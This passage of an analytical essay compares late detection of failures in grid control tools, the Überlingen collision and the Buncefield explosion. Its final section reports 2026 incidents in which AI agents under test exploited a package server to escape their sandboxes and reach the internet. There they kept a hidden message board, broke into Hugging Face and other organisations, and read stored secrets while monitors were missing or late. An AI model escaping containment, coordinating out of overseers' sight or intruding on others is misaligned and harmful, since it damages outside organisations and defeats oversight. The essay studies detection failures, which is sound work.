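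NERC attributed the fall both to companies no longer reporting partial losses and to many companies putting support staff on site around the clock, which kept more outages under 30 minutes. Canada offers a rough way to separate the two effects, because the new standard was not in effect in several provinces. Canadian reliability coordinators reported 3 losses of the state estimator or contingency analysis in 2018, 7 in 2019 and 8 in 2020. These numbers are small, but they did not fall, which suggests that the change in reporting explains much of the decline.

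None of the 220 events led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. This mostly shows that the grid had no serious trouble while the tools were out, though NERC took it as a sign that the systems were highly reliable. FirstEnergy's alarm failure also did no harm until lines began to fail. The calculation used earlier for GE's three million hours applies here. If every event had the same chance of leading to lost load, 220 harmless events would put the 95 percent upper bound on that chance at about 3 in 220, or 1.4 percent. At 73 events a year, that would allow up to about one case of lost load a year.

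### Why the tools fail

By the time of the report, NERC's analysts had examined 203 of the events. They could not identify a root cause in 68 of them, sometimes because a supplier's patch had fixed the problem without the utility learning what was wrong. Of the other 135, they attributed 27 percent to design and engineering and about half to management and organisation, which includes poor maintenance planning and failure to involve every affected department.

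They also recorded contributing causes, and one event could have several. Inadequate communications paths came up 69 times, software failures 56 times and poor data 39 times. In one case a telephone company's staff cut the fibre between several major substations and the data centre. Four complete losses came from badly configured networks that flooded themselves with traffic. Both losses of generation control came from bugs that utilities had introduced with routine software updates.

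NERC's category "Error not Detectable" is the closest match to FirstEnergy's failure. Its analysts recorded 36 such cases, or about one a month, and missing alarms were a major reason. Operators in these cases risked making decisions with old measurements, or with a contingency analysis that had stopped updating, as MISO's had in 2003. Several Canadian reliability coordinators had similar trouble in 2019 and 2020, when badly configured alarms meant that operators learned late of problems with their tools.

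### The maintenance team that lost its own connection

One of NERC's cases from 2018–2020 began with planned maintenance on a company's network. The network team, working from home, joined a conference call and connected to the company's systems through a virtual private network. Nobody from the control room was on the call.

During the work, a table that matches network addresses to physical devices became corrupted. When such a table is wrong, computers send data to the wrong device or to none, even if every cable and server is intact. The control room's connection to SCADA was interrupted. The network team was also briefly cut off and could not see what had happened to SCADA, which delayed the repair.

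The team had been relying on the network to check its own work on the network, so a mistake could disable both SCADA and the team's view of it. This was a common-cause failure, like the one that took down FirstEnergy's two servers. Inviting operators to the call would probably have made the outage much shorter, because they would have told the team as soon as they lost SCADA. NERC's conclusion that this could have prevented the incident is too strong, because an operator on the telephone could not have stopped the table from becoming corrupted.

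The alarm monitor that NERC requires might not have helped here. An alarm processor that receives no new data can keep running normally and sending its heartbeat. Suppose a line with a limit of 1,000 megawatts is carrying 900 when its data link fails. If the flow then rises to 1,100, the screen still shows 900 and the processor raises no alarm. NERC found alarm systems whose designers had overlooked this problem of stale data.

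Software can catch stale data by checking the age of each reading. If a measurement should arrive every four seconds, the EMS can mark it as suspect after 20 seconds, when five in a row are missing. For breaker positions, the software has to check when the last message arrived, not when the position last changed, because a breaker can properly stay closed for months. NERC's guidance lists measurements that have not updated within a set time as an example of bad data, but it does not mention breaker positions, which FirstEnergy's operators needed most.

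### Failures that never enter the count

A loss enters these statistics only if somebody notices it. If a data link freezes for an hour overnight while nothing happens on the grid, the company may never notice or report it. The 36 undetectable errors are only those that people eventually found, and nobody knows how many others there were. Outages shorter than 30 minutes are missing too, so the typical outage is shorter than the reported median of an hour. Short outages still matter, since FirstEnergy lost its second major line 26 minutes after its first.

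The figures also stop at 2020. NERC's *Agenda Reliability and Security Technical Committee* (2024) shows that a new edition of its reference document on losing EMS functions was up for approval in September 2024. NERC's *State of Reliability Overview* (2025) attributes the most severe outages of 2024 to weather. The problem also occurs in Australia, where market operator AEMO's *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA* (2024) describes a series of failures between January 2021 and November 2023.

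FirstEnergy's alarm failure would be hard to find in NERC's figures. NERC wrote that alarms had not started any of the losses at transmission companies, but it sorted the events by function and had no category for the alarm processor. If the lines had stayed up that afternoon, FirstEnergy would probably not have had to report the alarm failure under the 2019 standard, because its operators could still monitor and control the grid after 14:14.

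## The Überlingen mid-air collision of 2002

Just over a year before the Ohio blackout, planned technical work in Zurich removed an air traffic controller's main collision warning, and nobody told him. At 21:35:32 UTC on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace that Zurich controlled under an agreement between the German and Swiss air navigation services. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died. The times and distances in this section come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. Times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

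### How the conflict alert worked

Controllers around Zurich normally had to keep two aircraft at that altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A short-term conflict alert is software that projects radar tracks forward and warns the controller when two aircraft are about to come too close.

Zurich's system had two alerts. A visual one appeared on the radar screen 120 seconds before two aircraft would come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other with too little vertical separation. An acoustic one sounded only once they were within 6.5 miles. The Tupolev and the Boeing were closing at about 710 knots, so they covered the last 6.5 miles in about 33 seconds, which was the most warning the acoustic alert could give. The visual alert should have appeared 120 seconds earlier, about 153 seconds before the collision, which agrees with the BFU's figure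 of two and a half minutes.

That night the Swiss air navigation company, Skyguide, was redrawing the sectors of its upper airspace. At 21:13 the controller's workstation went into fallback mode, in which a simpler backup computer supplied the radar picture. The main computer kept running and could presumably still detect a conflict two and a half minutes ahead, but the work cut its link to the screens, so it could not display the visual alert. A separate line from the main computer to a loudspeaker stayed connected.

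Fallback mode also raised the required horizontal separation from 5 miles to 7. The acoustic alert was still set at 6.5 miles, so if two aircraft were converging at the same height, it could sound only after they were closer than the minimum.

### What the controller knew about the work

Skyguide had issued two written instructions about the new sectors, but neither listed how the work would affect each workstation. A memorandum of 25 June said that controllers would have to work in fallback mode. It did not explain that this meant losing the visual alert, or mention the telephone system, which the technicians also had to switch off.

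Neither of the two controllers on the night shift had read these documents, although their schedule allowed ten minutes a day for this. The BFU thought this made little difference, since the controllers would not have learned from the documents which functions they were losing. The supervisor mentioned the work only in general terms before he went home, and the system manager's briefing left out the effects of disconnecting the main computer.

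The controller knew that he was working in fallback mode. He remembered the 7-mile rule, and he tried to attach the Boeing's callsign to its radar symbol by hand because the system no longer did so automatically. But he did not know that the visual alert was off. Most of the Zurich controllers the investigators interviewed were also unsure which features fallback mode removed. The workstation showed an unavailable radar mode in red but did not indicate that the alert was missing.

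The BFU states in its findings that the controller was unaware that fallback mode had no visual alert, but says in its summary that he remembered this only later. He may have learned it at some point and not thought of it that night. In either case, he was working without the warning and had made no allowance for it.

### The last five and a half minutes

At about 21:15 the second controller went to rest in a lounge out of earshot. The remaining controller had one assistant, who was not qualified to direct aircraft. Neither controller knew then that a delayed Airbus would be arriving at Friedrichshafen, a small airport nearby. To handle it, the remaining controller had to roll his chair between his workstation and a second one, which had its own radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale.

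| Time | Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | 321 | The Tupolev's crew contact Zurich at 36,000 feet, the height the Boeing reached 21 seconds earlier |
| About 21:33:00 | About 150 | The visual alert would have appeared in Zurich |
| 21:33:24 | 128 | Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, get their own conflict alert |
| 21:33:36 | 116 | Karlsruhe starts trying to telephone Zurich |
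| 21:33:49 | 103 | Last moment for an instruction that would keep the required separation |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | Onboard systems tell the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:00 | 32 | The main computer issues the acoustic alert, which nobody hears |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear them |
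| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

When the Tupolev's crew first called, the aircraft were about 64 miles apart and approaching at right angles. The controller could have seen the conflict on his radar. The paper strips listing each flight's route and height did not reveal it alone, because they showed no common crossing point. If he had noticed the conflict, he would have told the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet, which its strip already showed it doing a little later.

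The controller was occupied with the Airbus. He tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on the backup telephone system, which had developed a fault. The main system had been off since 21:23. He had at first refused to let the technicians switch it off because he needed it, but he agreed a few minutes later when the departing system manager asked again, assured him that it would be back in about 15 minutes and pointed out that he still had the backup.

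Nobody told the neighbouring control centres that Zurich's phone lines were off. Zurich's manual required this but did not assign it to anyone. Karlsruhe's controllers tried the direct line eleven times and heard a busy signal, then a ringing tone. A busy signal normally means that someone is on the line, so they had no reason to think that the whole system was down. They had Zurich's public number in a written agreement between the two centres but had no time to try it. If Zurich had warned them, they could have had that number ready. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's neighbours in Ohio reached its operators by phone, but the operators did not believe them.

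The main telephone system was technically working again at 21:34:37, and three calls from Karlsruhe reached Zurich before the collision, but the controller did not answer them. Nobody had told him that the telephones were working, and by then he had turned his attention to the two aircraft.

### How much time each warning would have left

The response window, the same measure used for Ohio, lasted 218 seconds here. It opened at 21:30:11, when both aircraft were at the same height and under Zurich's control. The BFU calculated that the controller had to start his instruction by 21:33:49 to keep the required separation. The aircraft came within 7 miles of each other at 21:34:56, the Tupolev needed a minute to descend 1,000 feet at a normal rate, and the radio message took about seven seconds.

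| How the controller could have learned of the conflict | Detection delay | Time left before 21:33:49 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the radar when the Tupolev called | 0 s | 218 s |
| Visual alert | About 170 s | About 48 s |
| First call from Karlsruhe, if it had got through | 205 s | 13 s |
| Noticing it himself, as he did | About 278 s | −60 s |
| Acoustic alert | 289 s | −71 s |

With the visual alert, the Zurich controller would have had about 48 seconds to notice it, choose an instruction and begin speaking. It would have appeared on both of his radar screens, so he would probably have seen it even while dealing with the Airbus. As a rough comparison, Karlsruhe's controllers started telephoning 12 seconds after their own alert. The BFU called the 48 seconds ample time. That seems right for a single descent instruction, though a controller in the middle of a telephone call might have used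 up much of it.

The 21:33:49 deadline was for keeping the aircraft legally separated, and a later instruction could still have prevented the collision. At a descent rate of 1,000 feet a minute, each second of delay would have reduced the vertical separation by about 17 feet. If Karlsruhe had got through at 21:33:36 and spent 25 seconds explaining the problem, the Zurich controller could have told the Tupolev's crew to descend at 21:34:01, 12 seconds late. The Tupolev would then have been about 800 feet below the Boeing, and still descending, when they came within 7 miles of each other. That would have broken the separation rules but been much safer than what happened.

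According to the BFU, the controller's instruction, though a minute late, would have prevented the collision if the onboard systems had not intervened.

### Why both aircraft descended

Both aircraft carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of controllers. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. At the altitude of these flights, it issues a first warning, called a traffic advisory, about 48 seconds before the closest point. About 35 seconds before, it issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend.

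TCAS worked as designed that night. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so TCAS instructed its crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. But the Zurich controller was just finishing a message telling the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they had begun to do so. The Tupolev's co-pilot, who had no official role on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller then repeated his instruction, which seemed to confirm that they should follow him.

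The Boeing's pilots followed the TCAS instruction to descend. The controller did not know this, because TCAS had no automatic link to the ground and the crew's radio report coincided with a call from the Airbus on the other frequency. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and the image at 21:35:12 showed the Boeing about 100 feet lower, which was within normal tolerances. He saw that the Tupolev had started down, thought he had solved the problem and went back to handling the Airbus.

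A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS instructions. The Tupolev pilots' operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction but also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. International rules did not clearly cover what to do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions. The BFU recommended in October 2002 that pilots should have to follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous.

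If the controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend even 15 seconds earlier, their aircraft would probably have been below the Boeing when TCAS chose which aircraft should climb and which should descend. TCAS avoids making aircraft cross each other's altitude where it can, so it would probably also have told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

### How much the missing alert explains

The BFU blamed the controller's late instruction, the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS instructions, inadequate rules for using TCAS, and Skyguide's years of letting one controller work the night shift while the other rested. It did not list the missing visual alert as a cause, arguing that a conflict alert is only an additional safeguard and that controllers must be able to keep aircraft apart without one.

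This is a reasonable standard for judging how to run a control centre, but it understates the effect of losing the alert. The BFU itself concluded that the alert would have let the controller keep the aircraft properly apart, and that TCAS would not have activated. The missing alert very probably qualifies as a cause under NERC's test, which asks whether the accident could have happened without it.

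The missing alert explains why nothing drew the controller's attention to the conflict at about 21:33, but not why he had failed to notice it during the almost three minutes before that. Staffing explains more of that period. Under Zurich's manual, approach control required a controller's full attention, so the Airbus alone called for a second person. A colleague watching the upper airspace would have had up to 218 seconds to see the problem, instead of the 48 that the alert would have left. The BFU did not consider three aircraft too many for one person, but it concluded that the controller could not safely do all the jobs he had taken on that night.

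The telephone outage blocked Karlsruhe's warning, and the failed calls to Friedrichshafen kept the controller's attention away from the other two aircraft. The failed calls were probably more important, because a quick first call could have freed him to look at the upper airspace well before Karlsruhe's alert. The conflicting instructions explain how a late but still adequate order from the ground led to a collision.

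The same planned work disabled both the visual alert and the main telephone lines. On an ordinary night, controllers in Karlsruhe could have phoned a controller who missed a warning on his own screen.

### Losing an alarm on purpose

A bug stopped FirstEnergy's alarms, but Skyguide scheduled and approved its radar work in advance, and its technicians carried it out as planned. Someone familiar with the radar system could have listed beforehand what the controller would lose, but nobody gave him such a list, so for him it was still a silent failure.

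The company also had a safety unit that was supposed to assess changes like this one, but nobody told it about the work. A system manager and a technical expert stayed in the control room that night, and either might have helped, but the controller did not know why they were there and mistook the expert for another technician. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

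A timely warning might have changed the staffing too. The workstation went into fallback mode at 21:13, about two minutes before the second controller left. If the screen had shown then that the visual alert was off, both controllers could have decided to stay until the work was finished. The second might have left anyway, since traffic was light and resting was normal practice. But the controller who stayed had already shown some caution by refusing at first to give up the telephones, and the warning would have given him a better reason to keep refusing.

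In 2003 the BFU recommended that maintenance procedures state how the work will affect operations and which backups will still be available, and that controllers receive this information in time to prepare. In 2004 it recommended that workstations show when the conflict alert is unavailable, that acoustic warnings continue until a controller acknowledges them, and that calls switch automatically to the backup telephones if the main system is off.

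The on-screen indicator is the most important of these because it does not depend on anyone reading a memorandum or remembering a briefing, and it would also cover an unplanned failure. The acoustic alert needs a similar check. Zurich's staff switched it off during the day and on again at night, but the system did not record this. The BFU later found no fault in the equipment and treated the alert as available. Without a record, though, it is hard to be certain whether people in the room missed the sound or the loudspeaker never produced it.

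## The Buncefield fuel depot explosion of 2005

When the two aircraft collided near Überlingen, the controller had been without his visual alert for 22 minutes. A safeguard can be out of action for much longer if nobody has a reason to check it. At the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, a switch meant to stop a petrol tank from overfilling could not work, and the staff did not know this when the tank overflowed.

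The petrol vapour exploded at 06:01 on Sunday 11 December 2005. The blast registered 2.4 on the Richter scale, and the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for several days. The explosion injured 43 people but killed nobody, largely because few of the roughly 16,500 people who worked on the industrial estate next door were there so early on a Sunday.

The Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major hazards in England as the Competent Authority, investigated for more than four years. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011) traced the overflow to a stuck level gauge and an inoperable backup switch, and both faults to poor management.

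### Two safeguards on one tank

Tank 912 held about 6 million litres. Its gauge kept a small weight on a wire at the surface of the petrol, measured the level from the weight's position, and sent the reading to a screen in the control room. Software compared the reading with three alarm levels. The supervisors could set the lowest, and the other two were called "high" and "high-high".

The second safeguard was an independent switch near the top of the tank. It should have sounded an alarm and automatically closed the valves on the incoming pipelines if the petrol reached it. The switch shared no parts with the gauge, so a stuck gauge could not disable it.

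Total's staff ran this part of the depot for Hertfordshire Oil Storage, a joint venture between Total and Chevron. A contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, maintained the gauge and had installed the switch, which TAV Engineering made.

### The night of 10 December

At 18:50 on Saturday, petrol began to flow into Tank 912 from a pipeline whose flow rate was controlled from Kingsbury, in Warwickshire. The consignment was 8,400 cubic metres, but the tank had room for only 4,971 before the level reached the high alarm, so the night shift would have to divert the rest to another tank before morning. A stock check ended at about 01:30 and found nothing wrong.

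According to the Competent Authority, the gauge froze at 03:05. Most of the other times below come from *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (Steel, 2009), the High Court judgment on liability for the damage. The time for the switch is an estimate based on how fast the level was rising.

| Time | Minutes before overflow | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 03:05 | 135 | The gauge sticks at 12.188 metres |
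| 03:29 | 111 | The petrol passes the high alarm level, 12.630 metres |
| 03:34 | 106 | It passes the high-high alarm level, 12.730 metres |
| About 03:55 | About 85 | It reaches the independent switch, at 13.114 metres |
| 05:20 | 0 | The tank overflows |
| 05:38 | −18 | Cameras record a white mist near the tank |
| 05:50 | −30 | A tanker driver reports a smell of petrol and a strange mist |
| 06:01 | −41 | The vapour explodes |

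The overflow time is also a calculation. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, an independent body that supervised the official investigation, gave 05:20 in its initial report of 2006. The Competent Authority wrote only that petrol was spilling by 05:37. Steel estimated that about 300 tonnes of petrol, or roughly 400,000 litres, escaped, while the Competent Authority put the amount at more than 250,000 litres. Each figure is close to what the pipeline would have delivered between that account's overflow time and the explosion.

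The spill more likely began at the earlier time. A bund, or containment wall, surrounded the tank, and the vapour had to build up inside it before it could flow out past the cameras. That would explain an 18-minute gap between the first spill and the first visible mist.

The staff therefore had 135 minutes between the freeze and the overflow. They could have sent the petrol to another tank, which they had to do that night anyway, or telephoned another terminal to have the pipeline shut down. Even if either step had taken 15 minutes, they could have started as late as 05:05. But they learned of the problem at 05:50, a detection delay of 165 minutes. The time left, as the term is used for Ohio, was therefore minus 30 minutes.

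A working gauge would very probably have prevented the explosion. The supervisors sometimes let the level rise past the high alarm, and occasionally past the high-high alarm, when they were short of storage space. But they would have had 111 minutes to act after the first alarm, and the remedy was routine, whereas FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio would have had to cut power to part of Cleveland to prevent the 2003 blackout. A working switch would have been even more reliable than a gauge, because it would have closed the valves well over an hour before the overflow, whatever the supervisors were doing.

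Little time was left after 05:50, and the staff lost some of it through confusion. At 05:53 Kingsbury raised the flow from about 550 cubic metres an hour to 890 and then to more than 900, without telling the depot. At 05:59 one supervisor radioed the other that a tank seemed to have split. His colleague thought another pipeline, the Finaline, was filling Tank 912, so he diverted the Finaline. This cut off the supply to Tank 915 while Tank 912 continued to overflow.

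Two minutes later someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump. The Competent Authority thought a spark from the pump had probably ignited the vapour. In 2006 the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board had thought the main explosion most likely started in an emergency generator cabin outside the depot, though it also saw signs of an earlier flash at the pumphouse.

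### Why the frozen reading looked normal

All three alarms on the display used the reading from the stuck gauge. It had stuck at 12.188 metres, 44 centimetres below the high alarm level of 12.630 metres, so the software did not trigger an alarm. Three alarms gave a supervisor who missed the first one another chance to respond, but they offered no protection against a faulty gauge.

A flat line in grid load, like those on FirstEnergy's charts, is always suspicious, but the level in a fuel tank stays constant whenever its valves are shut. A supervisor could tell that the reading was false only if he knew petrol was flowing in and noticed that it had not changed the reading.

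The display made that difficult because the gauging system had one screen for all the tanks and could show the full details of only one at a time. That night the window for Tank 912 was behind four others, at or near the back of the stack. Steel found that neither supervisor noticed the unchanging reading.

Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Buncefield* (2025) goes further and says the operators did not know that Tank 912 was being filled. This is probably too strong. At 19:02, just after the shift change, someone in the control room entered data on the petrol going into that tank. The supervisor who diverted the Finaline at 05:59 also believed that Tank 912 was filling, but was mistaken about which pipeline was filling it. This evidence better fits the Competent Authority's account that the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

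A supervisor who thought the Finaline was filling Tank 912 might not have expected an alarm before he went home. The Finaline was delivering less than half as much petrol per hour as the pipeline supplying Tank 912, and the tank the Finaline was filling had enough room to take petrol past the end of the shift.

### What would have exposed the stuck gauge

If petrol flows into a tank at a rate *Q*ᵢₙ and out at a rate *Q*ₒᵤₜ, then over a time *t* the level should rise by

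Δ*h* = (*Q*ᵢₙ − *Q*ₒᵤₜ)*t* / *A*

where *A* is the area of the petrol's surface. The times at which the petrol passed the alarm levels imply an area of about 490 square metres. With 550 cubic metres an hour coming in and nothing going out, the level should have risen by about 19 centimetres every ten minutes. The displayed level did not change by a millimetre. By 05:20 about 1,240 cubic metres had entered the tank since the freeze, roughly a fifth of its capacity, and the screen still showed it 96.41 percent full.

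According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the depot's gauging system could raise an alarm when the tank level did not match the filling data, but the depot had not upgraded. The supervisors could not easily make the comparison themselves because they had no access to the pipeline's monitoring system, which would have shown whether petrol was flowing and how fast. Instead, they had to estimate the flow from the rising level in the tank, which is impossible when the gauge is stuck.

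They could still have made a rougher check with a clock. At the start of the shift, the tank had room for 4,971 cubic metres below the high alarm, and the expected flow was about 500 cubic metres an hour. The alarm should have sounded within ten hours, by about 04:45. If it had not sounded by then, something was wrong with the gauge, the flow or the plan, and they had about 35 minutes to find out which.

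The supervisors already had a suitable tool, a small alarm clock they had brought into the control room mainly to keep track of fuel batches on the Finaline. They sometimes used it as a reminder that a tank was nearly full, but they had improvised this themselves. The depot had no proper written procedure for filling tanks, even after a near miss in August 2003, and each of the eight supervisors used the alarms in his own way.

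### Fourteen earlier failures

The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times, about once a week, since the tank returned to service on 31 August 2005 after maintenance. The Investigation Board later pointed out that mechanical gauges of this type can fail in several ways, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield report targets level gauging systems* (2007). But nobody established why this one kept sticking.

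Supervisors sometimes freed the stuck gauge by "stowing" it, which meant raising it to its highest position and letting it settle back onto the petrol. At other times they called in Motherwell. The reading usually came back and the tank stayed in use, but the underlying fault remained, as it had after the server restart in Ohio.

The record of these failures was too patchy to reveal a pattern. The depot's electronic defect log did not include the 14 failures, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Supervisors had about 15 unpaid minutes to hand over between shifts, and the handover form covered only the Finaline. Motherwell's staff did not ask why the depot kept calling them back to the same gauge.

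At least one supervisor saw the danger and asked for a second independent switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. His reasoning was sound, but if Motherwell had installed and tested another switch of the same model in the same way, it would probably have had the same fault as the first.

### A switch that could pass its tests and still not work

A deck floated on the petrol inside the tank. If the deck rose far enough, it would lift a weight hanging from the switch, which would raise a magnet and set off the alarm and shutdown. To test the switch without filling the tank, a technician raised a lever on the outside, which also raised the magnet.

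TAV had designed the switch so that customers could also use it to detect a low level, which the technician tested by lowering the lever. On a tank like 912, which needed only a high-level switch, the lower position had no use and was dangerous because it prevented the rising deck from setting off the alarm. The lever had to stay horizontal, and a padlock was supposed to hold it there.

Motherwell's staff seem to have thought that the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it in July 2004. TAV had not told them or the depot that the switch depended on the padlock. The depot's safety rules called for a formal review when staff replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried out the review, which might have revealed that the new switch needed a padlock.

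The depot tested the switch periodically, but these tests could not reveal the problem. When a technician raised the lever, the alarm worked and the switch passed. Without a padlock, he could then leave the lever in the lower position, or it could fall there by itself, making the switch useless between tests. The next test would not detect this, because it also began with raising the lever, which moved the magnet into the alarm position wherever the lever had been.

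Steel found that the switch was out of position on 11 December because nobody had padlocked it after a recent test, so the test itself probably left the switch disabled. A technician could have discovered the fault by looking at the lever after letting go of it, or by lifting the weight, as the floating deck would, while leaving the lever where it normally rested.

Staff at the depot had also become used to working without this safeguard. They knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 had failed, but kept using the tank for almost three months before the new one was installed. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had no working switch for at least nine months. The Competent Authority found that managers did not look at the switches and the unreliable gauges together. If they had, they could have restricted filling or arranged extra checks.

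The control room had another safeguard that did not work, a red "stop" button on the tank displays that was supposed to close the valves beside the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, some of the supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell had never tested it. Pressing it once during a drill would have revealed the fault, though a working button would not have helped much that night because the supervisors learned of the overflow so late.

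Courts convicted five companies over the accident. HSE's *Buncefield response* puts their combined fines and costs at almost £10 million, although the amounts the Competent Authority lists add up to about £8.4 million. Total and Hertfordshire Oil Storage paid most of the fines. TAV and Motherwell, which supplied and installed the switch, were each fined £1,000.

TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on a padlock. In 2006 the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board warned that many similar sites in Britain and abroad relied on the same type of switch. The regulators issued a safety alert and ordered the suppliers to send users new instructions and labels. Many of those users had also assumed the padlock was a security measure and left it off. Their switches could have been inoperable for years without anyone noticing,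 as long as the gauges on their tanks kept working.

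## Late detection of AI agents' unauthorised actions in 2026

In 2026, AI developers learned late that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or command line, to carry out a long task by itself. Developers monitor agents with software that reviews their reasoning and actions and alerts a person when something looks wrong. In the best-documented case, the developer had not been running its most useful monitors at all on the work during which this happened, whereas Buncefield had a backup switch that could not work.

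In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent had reportedly got into an Australian Medicare portal in June. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes that case as the hacking of a national healthcare database. According to Anadolu Agency, another AI developer, Anthropic, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests.

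| Case | First break-in | Developer knew | Detection delay | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days | Australian government on 10 September |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | April | By 30 July | At most 91 to 120 days | The public on 30 July |

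The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report, which gives many of the times to the minute. The dates for the other two cases are less precise and less well documented. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could stop its own agent once it knew, but only the Australian authorities could check what the portal had exposed, and they did not hear about it for another 10 to 40 days.

These delays do not seem unusual. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has collected 59 public reports of agents doing harm their operators did not intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies may have known well before they disclosed, so the typical detection delay was probably shorter. But the list includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. ITPro reported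 in November that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, which would make 59 a very small sample.

### How late the Hugging Face alert came

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and agents exploited flaws in that server to get to the internet. They also used the server to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research.

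The agents were looking for answers to their test tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among these. Some of the 198 may have been impossible.

| Time (UTC) | Hours since first internet access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | 0 | Agents reach the internet |
| 9 July, 08:30 | 32.4 | They break into an application that a customer runs on Modal, a cloud computing service |
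| 11 July, 04:38 | 76.5 | They extract confidential data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | 88.0 | They run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 00:50 | 120.7 | They download Hugging Face's source code |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | 276.0 | OpenAI's security software raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | 281.5 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
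| 20 July | – | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

In the response-window model used for Ohio, the window opened when agents that should have been offline reached the internet, and closed when they first took data from Hugging Face. The window (*W*) therefore lasted about 76.5 hours. OpenAI's alert came 276 hours after it opened (*D*), so *L* was about −199 hours. The alert was more than eight days too late, whereas FirstEnergy's operators still had 21 minutes left.

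A break-in has no single point of no return like the failure of the Sammis-Star line, so the end of the window depends partly on what was meant to be protected. The window ended on 9 July, with the break-in at Modal's customer, if the aim was to protect every outside organisation, and on 13 July if it was only to protect Hugging Face's source code. Even by the later date, the alert was 155 hours late.

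OpenAI also needed five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's own cloud. With the same response time, OpenAI would have needed an alert by about 23:00 on 10 July to protect Hugging Face.

The security software raised the alert on 19 July because of unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, which agents had started attacking again. The alert did not concern the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had attacked only outsiders, OpenAI might have learned of that break-in even later, or only when Hugging Face traced it.

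Hugging Face had detected the intrusion by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, after OpenAI got in touch again, Hugging Face said its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. Each company held part of the evidence, as AEP and FirstEnergy did in 2003. If Hugging Face had already noticed the name on 17 July and mentioned it, it and OpenAI could have made the connection that day.

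### The warnings before 8 July

The calculation above favours OpenAI because it assumes that nobody needed to act before 8 July. On 26 May, agents in earlier training runs had used the package server to reach the internet. Counted from that date, the window lasted 45 days. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have had. But the leaders who handled the security response in early July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

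On 27 June the security software flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks later. Perhaps the staff expected this kind of activity from a hacking test, much as AEP's staff expected relays to trip a healthy line now and then.

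Heavy agent activity then crashed the package server late on 4 July. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator rights. They took the server offline, closed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight and had a new message board by that afternoon.

The rebuild did not change the model. OpenAI noted that it had trained the agents behind the new board during the weeks when the old board and internet access were available.

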